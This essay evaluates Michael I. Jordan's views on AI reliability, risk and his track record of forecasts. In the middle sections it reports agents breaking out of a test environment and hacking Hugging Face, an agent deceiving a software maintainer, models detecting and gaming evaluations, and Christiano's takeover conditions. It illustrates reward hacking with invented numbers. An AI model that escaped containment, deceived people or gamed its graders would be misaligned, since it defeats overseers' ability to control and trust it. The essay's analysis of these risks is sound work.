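*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes much of the hallucination problem to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it scores best by always guessing. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 50% sure. OpenAI published an example with the paper, from a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost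 never declined to answer. A small GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated the best systems of late 2026 are. But they show that developers can reduce overconfidence considerably, and that next-word prediction doesn't necessarily cause it. Jordan's statement to Schrepel that the models sound equally certain whatever you tell them is too sweeping.

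His older point about data provenance is more convincing. In the May 2026 interview he said that data should carry a record of its age as it moves between systems, so that a ten-year-old survival rate for an operation automatically gets wider error bars. He told Schrepel that nobody tracks how old or representative a language model's data is. A model can be well calibrated on average over thousands of exam questions and still be badly wrong about the few whose answers are out of date.

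### Prediction-powered inference

Jordan's group has a partial remedy that works with any model, including one whose workings nobody understands. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a researcher who has a model's predictions for a large number of cases, N, and the true values for a small number, n. The researcher wants an average over the whole population. The estimate is

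average prediction over the N cases + average of (true value − prediction) over the n checked cases.

The second term corrects the model's bias. The hospital that took three percentage points off its model's rate was doing exactly this. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the predictions ÷ N).

When N is very large, the margin depends almost entirely on how much the model's errors vary. If they vary less than the true values do, a small sample gives a narrower margin than it would without the model.

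Suppose a forestry agency has satellite predictions of the amount of wood on 10,000 plots, averaging 110 tons per plot (the numbers here are invented). A crew measures 100 randomly chosen plots and finds an average of 100 tons, while the model's predictions for those plots average 110. The standard deviation is 50 tons for both the true amounts and the predictions, and 10 tons for the prediction errors.

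| Method | Estimate (tons) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions only | 110 | 109 to 111 |
| Measured plots only | 100 | 90 to 110 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 100 | 98 to 102 |

Using a model's predictions alone can give a narrow range of estimates that misses the true value. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that this happened to his group with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They asked whether proteins with loose, fluctuating strands were more likely to be phosphorylated, a chemical change that cells use to switch proteins on and off. There were too few laboratory structures to tell. With AlphaFold's 200 million predictions, they got a very precise answer that was far from the true one. He suspected that the training data held few such proteins. AlphaFold reports its confidence in each part of a structure, but those scores don't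 give the margin of error for a question its designers never considered. When the group added a little laboratory data, the range included the true value and stayed fairly narrow.

Jordan thinks this will happen often, because scientists ask about things at the edge of knowledge, where a model has seen the fewest examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with guarantees that hold however the model works. They note that survey statisticians already had it for averages.

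If the satellite predictions were unrelated to the real plots, the method's margin in the example would be about 14 tons, worse than the 10 tons from ignoring the model. A follow-up, *PPI++* (2023), addresses this by estimating from the data how much weight to give the predictions, which can be none. The basic version also assumes that the checked cases come from the same population as the rest, though the original paper covers some cases where they don't.

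A chatbot's user needs to know how far to trust a single answer, and the method can't measure that, just as it couldn't for a single ultrasound scan. Jordan mentions conformal prediction for that purpose. It uses a model's past errors to return a set of answers wide enough to contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. It too works only if the new question resembles the old ones.

### AGI as a goal

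Jordan objects to AGI mainly as a goal. In July 2025 he described it as an amped-up term for machines that would surpass human cognitive abilities, "whatever that might mean". A month later he said this vagueness bothered him less than the goal's omission of social welfare, which designers then treat as an afterthought. By May 2026 he was calling AGI "a PR term" that distorts research and confuses young people.

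Jordan is less dismissive of superintelligence than his reputation suggests. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) said that Jordan had long called the concept absurd. Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He thinks a society should discuss far-fetched things from time to time, and objects only when such talk dominates the discourse, as he thought it had that summer.

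Jordan worries about people in their twenties. As he sees it, they want to build things that help their families, and famous researchers tell them either that the technology will wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing" and said it bothered him more than anything else in the debate. He may well be right about the mood, but he offers impressions rather than a survey, and students could equally be discouraged by seeing what the systems can do. A prediction can also do harm and still be true. In the same interview, he said of the idea of fusing many artificial brains into something far more powerful: "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." That might be sensible career advice for a 20-year-old, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the idea is true and dangerous.

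### Hinton's copies

In the October 2026 interview Jordan said Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. By Jordan's account, Hinton thinks we could then make as many copies as we like and combine what they learn, leading to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan found none of these steps credible. He had been a little more generous in August 2025, when he discussed a similar argument and said "the scaling part, I guess, is okay".

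Hinton's own version starts instead from a difference between computers and brains. He told the BBC in May 2023 that the kind of intelligence researchers were developing is "very different from the intelligence we have". People are biological systems and share knowledge slowly, through talk and writing. Digital systems can run many copies of the same network, each learning separately and sharing what it learns at once, as if whenever one of 10,000 people learned something, all of them knew it. This argument doesn't require anyone to have understood the brain.

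Copies of a network also share what they learn. To train a large network, engineers run many copies on different batches of data. Each copy computes how its weights should change, and all of them apply the average of those changes, so they stay identical and each benefits from the data the others processed. Jordan has spent his career on such algorithms, so he can hardly mean that this sharing is impossible.

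Jordan has a better case against the last step. Using a chatbot usually doesn't change its weights, so deployed copies don't automatically pool their experience. A thousand copies reading a thousand books will learn faster than one, but that alone doesn't take them beyond what is in the books. Runaway growth needs something more, such as AI systems that do the research to build better ones. Jordan said in May 2026 that recursive self-improvement "just feels like a metaphor" and that he didn't see it getting out of control. But calling it a metaphor doesn't settle whether AI systems speed up AI research, which researchers can measure.

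### Motives, theater and bad engineering

Much of what Jordan told Cerf concerns the people who give the warnings. He said Hinton has never created a company that offers real services to real people. In his view, young employees who resign from AI companies with a public warning are naive, want to feel virtuous, and already have their stock options. He called lab leaders' appeals for regulation "theater", a way to look like the good guys while they carry on and try to control how governments regulate them. He also expected that once their companies went public, these leaders would excuse a missed target by saying they were busy saving humanity.

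Some of this is plausible. Companies do lobby for rules that suit them, and Jordan is right that a chief executive's alarm is weak evidence of danger, but it is also weak evidence of safety, because people can profit from true statements. The charge fits Hinton badly, because he has no quarterly targets to make excuses for. Jordan made an exception for Yoshua Bengio, his former postdoctoral researcher, who "takes action" and works directly on safety. But Bengio has given much the same warning as Hinton. Jordan distinguished between the two men's conduct but did not explain why someone whose work he respects finds the danger credible.

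Jordan's use of the word "theater" does not mean that he opposes regulation. In his model of the data market, for instance, a regulator can choose a minimum level of privacy by comparing the total benefit to users, platforms and buyers under different minimums.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cerf asked whether to see this as "fear marketing" or as a sign of something new in the models. Jordan said it was both, but he mainly blamed bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. Sabin (2026) supports his criticism of the engineering in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Still, the breakout also shows that the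 agents can be dangerous when engineers are careless. Jordan's comparison is a good argument for stricter engineering, and most of the people he calls doomers would gladly accept it.

### Does the case for risk need a brain?

Jordan mocked the idea that the agents were "self-aware" and looking for a way to destroy humans. Paul Christiano's case for the risk doesn't depend on self-awareness or a theory of the brain. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, in a series that Hinton hosts.

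Field (2026) reports the core of the argument in *'Sock puppets'*. Training of this kind rewards a system for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and as systems become more capable they learn to game the grading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company rewards an agent whenever its repair of a program passes a test. An honest repair passes 60% of the time and a trick passes 90%, so training favors the trick. If a reviewer catches half of the tricks, their success rate falls to 45% and training favors the honest repair. But if a more capable agent's tricks get past the reviewer four times in five, they succeed 72% of the time, and training favors them again unless the agent's honest repairs have improved as much. Kalai and colleagues found the same fault in exams that reward guessing.

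Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude deceived a software maintainer to complete its task. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his further warning that systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want.

Jordan has the right tools for this problem, because he has spent years studying what to do when the other party knows something you don't, and Christiano is describing an extreme case of that. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that engineers need not understand a system's internal workings as long as its behavior is predictable enough to build around. But a system that recognizes tests gives its examiners a biased sample of that behavior, and prediction-powered inference fails if the checked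 cases differ from the rest in ways nobody has modeled. His contracts for regulators also assume that a product behaves the same in trials as in use.

In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. For that to happen, the systems must outdo people at the things that confer power, training must leave them with goals nobody intended, and people must fail to notice or stop them in time. None of these conditions requires that we have figured out human intelligence, so the argument does not need the premise that Jordan attacks most often.

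Some of Jordan's other remarks do bear on the risk of extinction. He doubts that any system could know enough, because so much knowledge is local and fleeting. But a system could gain power without knowing things like what everyone wants for lunch, and Christiano expects it to exploit people's ignorance of one another by recruiting allies and playing groups with conflicting goals against each other. Jordan also points to autopilots, which made flying much safer by combining automation with a human who can step in. That is a real success, but autopilots don't behave better when they are being inspected, as an AI system might. In May 2026 he said he didn't think robots would take over, because there is too much good in human nature. That is a reason to want people in charge, but it doesn't ensure that they will be. He worries more about how AI will affect the balance between labor and capital,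 which is reasonable but doesn't rule out worrying about extinction too.

Christiano's case also has gaps. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He told the Toronto audience that over three years of development at full speed, the risk is "something like a coin flip". These are one well-informed person's judgments, and Jordan could fairly ask how uncertain they are. The known incidents also involve agents that cheated to finish a task someone had set them, which falls short of seeking lasting control over anything.

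Jordan could reply that good engineers learn to prevent such cheating. Christiano partly agrees, since he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. For later systems, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control, and he would pause the training of larger models now, until companies and governments have a reliable way to slow down later. He and Jordan disagree mainly about whether ordinary engineering will keep working once the systems are much more capable than the people checking them. Jordan has said little about that question, because he regards such systems as science fiction.

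## How have Jordan's predictions held up?

Jordan calls superintelligence science fiction. How much weight to give this view depends partly on how well he has judged the pace of progress before. Since 2014 he has made about a dozen forecasts, most without a deadline.

### The big-data winter

In October 2014 Jordan told Gomes that within two to five years people would say big data had died and had been wrong. He said it would then be "very hard to get resources to do data analysis" for a while. His prediction puts the start of the winter between October 2016 and October 2019.

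Writers were declaring big data dead about when Jordan had predicted they would. Fortune (2018) opened a report on the merger of Cloudera and Hortonworks, two pioneers of the big-data software Hadoop, with the words "Remember big data?". Park (2019), in *The Death of Big Data and the Emergence of the Multicloud Era*, dated the death to 5 June 2019, when Cloudera announced its chief executive's resignation. CIO Dive reported that month that Cloudera had lost a third of its value, and that its competitor MapR could not find new funding and expected to lay off 122 people. Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought MapR that August in what Datanami's review of the year, *2019* (2019), called a fire sale.

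But money for data analysis did not disappear. The market research firm IDC put worldwide revenue from big data and business analytics at $122 billion in 2015, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hungry industries to drive rapid global Big Data revenue growth* (2016). In April 2019, IDC (2019) expected $189.1 billion for that year, 55% more than in 2015. AI start-ups raised over $40.4 billion in 2018, compared with $1.3 billion in 2010, according to *HAI Institute’s latest AI Index Report*. Public research funding was flatter. The US National Science Foundation spent $169.62 million on its main data-science program in fiscal 2018 and requested $147.24 million for 2020, according to NSF's *Harnessing the Data Revolution for 21st-Century Science and Engineering (HDR)*. That 13% cut would have been too small to count as a winter.

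Even the articles declaring big data dead didn't call it a mistake. Park thought attention had moved from collecting data to processing it in real time, and Fortune described an ordinary software business starting to mature. Some companies that sold one kind of data storage did badly, but people who analyzed data found plenty of work under the name "AI", a label Jordan dislikes. Jordan was right that the buzzword would fade, but he was wrong about the money, which was what mattered to researchers.

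### Decades for error bars

Jordan also told Gomes that dependable error bars at scale would take "decades to get right". Twelve years is too short to confirm that prediction. Early success would have refuted it, but no one has succeeded yet. In November 2026 Jordan was still complaining to Schrepel that language models lack error bars, though he is not a neutral judge of his own forecast.

A hospital alarm gives more independent evidence and also tests Jordan's warning about provenance. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, built a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It developed the model using records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested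 it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and it missed another 1,709 sepsis cases.

The Covid-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients. In a second study, of 24 hospitals in the pandemic's first weeks, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off the alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%. The Michigan hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020, as Finlayson and colleagues recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Some of the extra alarms may have been right, because severe Covid can cause sepsis and hospitals had sent their healthier patients home.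 Part of the earlier gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Still, hospitals were relying on accuracy figures from other places and earlier years, which is the mistake Jordan found in the interpretation of his wife's ultrasound scan.

### A city that is not near a river

When asked in 2014 what he would do with a billion dollars, Jordan said he would spend it on language research, and he gave an example of a question that Google couldn't handle: "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" One difficulty was the word "not", which search engines of the time handled badly.

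The answer is probably Oakland. Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose, Fresno, Sacramento and Long Beach all have a river in or beside them, so San Francisco comes first and Oakland second. If the concrete channel of the Los Angeles River doesn't count as a river, Los Angeles comes first and San Francisco second. A current chatbot can work through the list and state which assumption it made.

Jordan expected systems to start in a narrow field, such as geography, and slowly widen, as speech recognition had gone from single words to whole sentences. Instead, systems mostly became broad first and reliable in particular fields later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) described GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict many kinds of text. Shown a few sample questions, GPT-3 answered 71% of a set of trivia questions without looking anything up, about as well as systems built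 for the purpose. Jordan had hedged a little, telling Gomes that how far one could get without restricting the field was "an empirical question".

### How long is the foreseeable future?

In the 2018 essay, Jordan wrote that computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". He gave no date, but the forecast would be wrong if computers matched people soon. What counts as soon depends on what people would use the forecast for. A student who began a doctorate in 2018 was choosing a field for at least ten years, so a breakthrough within eight would count against Jordan.

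In mathematics, it came within eight years. The research group Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems whose most difficult part is Tier 4. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

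Jordan could fairly answer that he wrote about real-world situations, where people may not know which information matters. In his story, for example, nobody told the geneticist that the pixels on her scanner mattered. A mathematical problem, by contrast, comes with everything needed to solve it, and a computer can check the proof.

Software is somewhere in between, because a program has to pass tests but also has to suit the people who use it. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR found that the best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. Kahn also reports METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast by October 2026, probably mainly because AI was automating the work. The true figure could range from 30% faster to three times as fast, and Anthropic restricted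 what METR could examine. Even a 30% speedup would be a large effect on real work, as opposed to benchmark tasks.

For office work, experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared documents, spreadsheets and designs from models with those of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. The best model that September matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 did so in 71%. But each task came with a clear request and the necessary files, while a large part of many jobs is finding out what a client forgot to mention. According to Kahn's newsletter, many models remain poor at basic office tasks.

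Jordan had also listed meaning, causality, uncertainty and long-term goals as unsolved. Language models have made enormous progress with meaning, at least judging by what they write and do. They handle uncertainty better than before, but still unevenly. Agents pursue goals for hours or days, though people usually set those goals.

Causality is the hardest of the four to score. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. It was right 97% of the time, but it was working from the names. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin and colleagues replaced the names with letters and found that 17 models did little better than chance. The models in both studies are old, and the second task is the kind of formal puzzle at which newer ones have improved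 most. But real-world data often fits several causal explanations that only an experiment can tell apart, and a model that reasons better may design a better experiment but still has to wait for the result.

*Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021) reported Jordan's view that AI was "nowhere near advanced enough" to replace people in many tasks involving reasoning and real-world knowledge. That was a reasonable description of 2021, but as a forecast for the next five years it has failed for formal reasoning and is failing for a growing part of real-world work.

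One reason for the error appears in his 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Michael I. Jordan*). Asked about AI's deeper aspirations, Jordan said that "those are 500 years from now" and compared them to ancient Greeks wishing to reach the moon. His reason was that scientists have no clue how the brain computes. Yet he had argued in 2014 that neural networks became powerful once researchers stopped insisting on imitating the brain. If that was right, ignorance of the brain was weak evidence of how long those aspirations would take to achieve.

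### Driverless taxis

Jordan claimed that a good transport system for cars would look like air-traffic control rather than a collection of separate drivers. In the 2021 debate that AIhub published, he told Hanson that he disliked the word "autonomy" and that planes that each decided for themselves would probably produce chaos. He also said that makers of self-driving cars know they could build a perfectly good system tomorrow if human drivers left the road.

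Human drivers are still on the roads, and driverless cars now operate among them. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. Each car relies mainly on its own sensors and maps, so the cars could drive safely without a city-wide network.

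A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports Jordan's side of the argument. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and stopped taxis added to the jams. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, so most individual decisions went well, and the failure was in the queue of requests that all the cars shared.

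Driverless taxis also don't by themselves stop a thousand people from choosing the same road. Jordan's forecast about the transport system is therefore still unresolved, but anyone who took it to mean that individual self-driving cars wouldn't work was wrong.

### The artificial chemist arrives

Jordan told Hanson he had once read that DeepMind planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. He called the idea "so wrong on so many levels" and repeated his point that chemical engineers had not waited for an artificial chemist. He dismissed DeepMind's game-playing programs as a parlor trick built on beautiful mathematics, and thought the company should work directly on problems like protein folding.

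For a few years this looked like good advice. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized model. But general-purpose models have since begun to do some of the work of specialized ones. OpenAI (2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets tried, and about 11% of the designs bound their target. Specialized models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

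The artificial chemist was much closer than Jordan thought, and a laboratory planning ten years of work in 2018 would have done well to prepare for one. This doesn't affect Jordan's point about the history of chemical engineering, and hospitals that fixed their records in 2018 would have helped patients in the meantime.

### Passing for human

In his 2019 rejoinder, Jordan expected companies to boast soon that they had solved the Turing test. He had reason to suspect this, since Google had already shown off a program that phoned restaurants and said "um" like a person. He told Fridman that such calls were a bit of a PR stunt.

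The first convincing pass of the Turing test came from a university in 2025. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games with 284 participants. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If the machine were indistinguishable from a person, judges would pick it half the time.

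| Machine | Share of games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who uses slang | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character to play | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |

In the Turing test, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three-quarters of the time, but only when the model was told to play a character. The test therefore measured acting as much as thinking, which is roughly why Jordan never cared for it. OpenAI announced the milestone in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), but mostly remarked on how little daily life had changed. Jordan was wrong about "soon", and he expected more fanfare than the milestone received.

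The automatic transcript of the Fridman interview garbles Jordan's 2020 remark about conversation. In the transcript, he says that a computer able to understand language and hold a dialogue like theirs "can happen in our lifetime". He then says that a program could fake it by reusing old human sentences, but of deep understanding he says, "no, it's not going to happen". The rest of the passage makes sense only if he said it would *not* happen in our lifetime.

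Machines have held such dialogues for several years, on technical subjects and aloud. Jordan could still argue that they lack "deep" understanding, a word he did not define. But he contrasted deep understanding with recycling sentences people had already written, and a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be doing more than that. He also told Fridman that he didn't expect demonstrations over the next five or ten years to impress him, but about five years later he called language models "surprisingly good".

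His forecast about brain implants has held up better so far. He predicted that people would "absolutely" be able to move a cursor by thought, and Neuralink's first patient did so in 2024. He did not expect a deep link between brain and computer this century, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

### Will OpenAI and Anthropic collapse?

Jordan's latest forecasts are about the economics of AI. At a February 2025 conference, reported by HEC Paris, he said that the race to build the biggest language model "is not feasible and is going to ruin us". In October 2026 he told Cerf he was "almost certain" that companies would move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Jordan thought the shift could make OpenAI and Anthropic collapse, without necessarily bringing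 down the economy.

So far, customers have kept paying. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so a large loss of customers would hurt it badly. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's growth rate was stagnating.

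Estimates of how much open-weight models are used differ widely by source. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models handled 11% of large companies' language-model work, down from 19% a year earlier. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models, found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of its traffic. Its users can switch models more easily than a bank with security rules and a signed contract can. Both figures are a year old and predate Jordan's forecast, so they are only a starting point for judging it.

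Jordan's argument is plausible for routine work, where a model six months behind is good enough and costs less. It is weaker where customers will pay for the best model, as many programmers do. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found something of a market in code, but doubted that the company would lead forever.

### The scores

| Forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence in the verdict |
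|---|---|---|---|
| A big-data winter within two to five years | 2014 | Wrong: the buzzword faded on time, but funding grew | High |
| Decades before error bars are dependable | 2014 | Open, and on course so far | Medium |
| Question answering spreads from narrow fields outward | 2014 | Right that it would improve, mostly wrong about the route | High |
| No match for human abstract reasoning about real situations in the foreseeable future | 2018 | Failed for formal problems, failing for much real-world work | Medium |
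| Good transport will resemble air-traffic control | 2018 | Open: driverless taxis work without it, but traffic remains | Medium |
| Human-like AI is too far off to wait for | 2018 | Looks wrong for plans of ten years or more | Medium |
| Companies will soon trumpet a solved Turing test | 2019 | Partly right: a pass came in 2025, with little fanfare | Medium |
| No real dialogue with a machine in our lifetime | 2020 | Wrong about dialogue; "deep understanding" is undefined | High for dialogue, low for understanding |
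| AI's deeper aspirations are 500 years away | 2020 | Almost certainly far too long | High |
| No deep link between brain and computer this century | 2020 | Open | Low |
| The race for the biggest language model is not feasible and will be ruinous | 2025 | Open: revenue and spending are both still growing | Low |
| Companies will move to open-weight models | 2026 | Open | Low |
| That move could sink OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 | Open, and no sign of it in Anthropic's revenue | Low |
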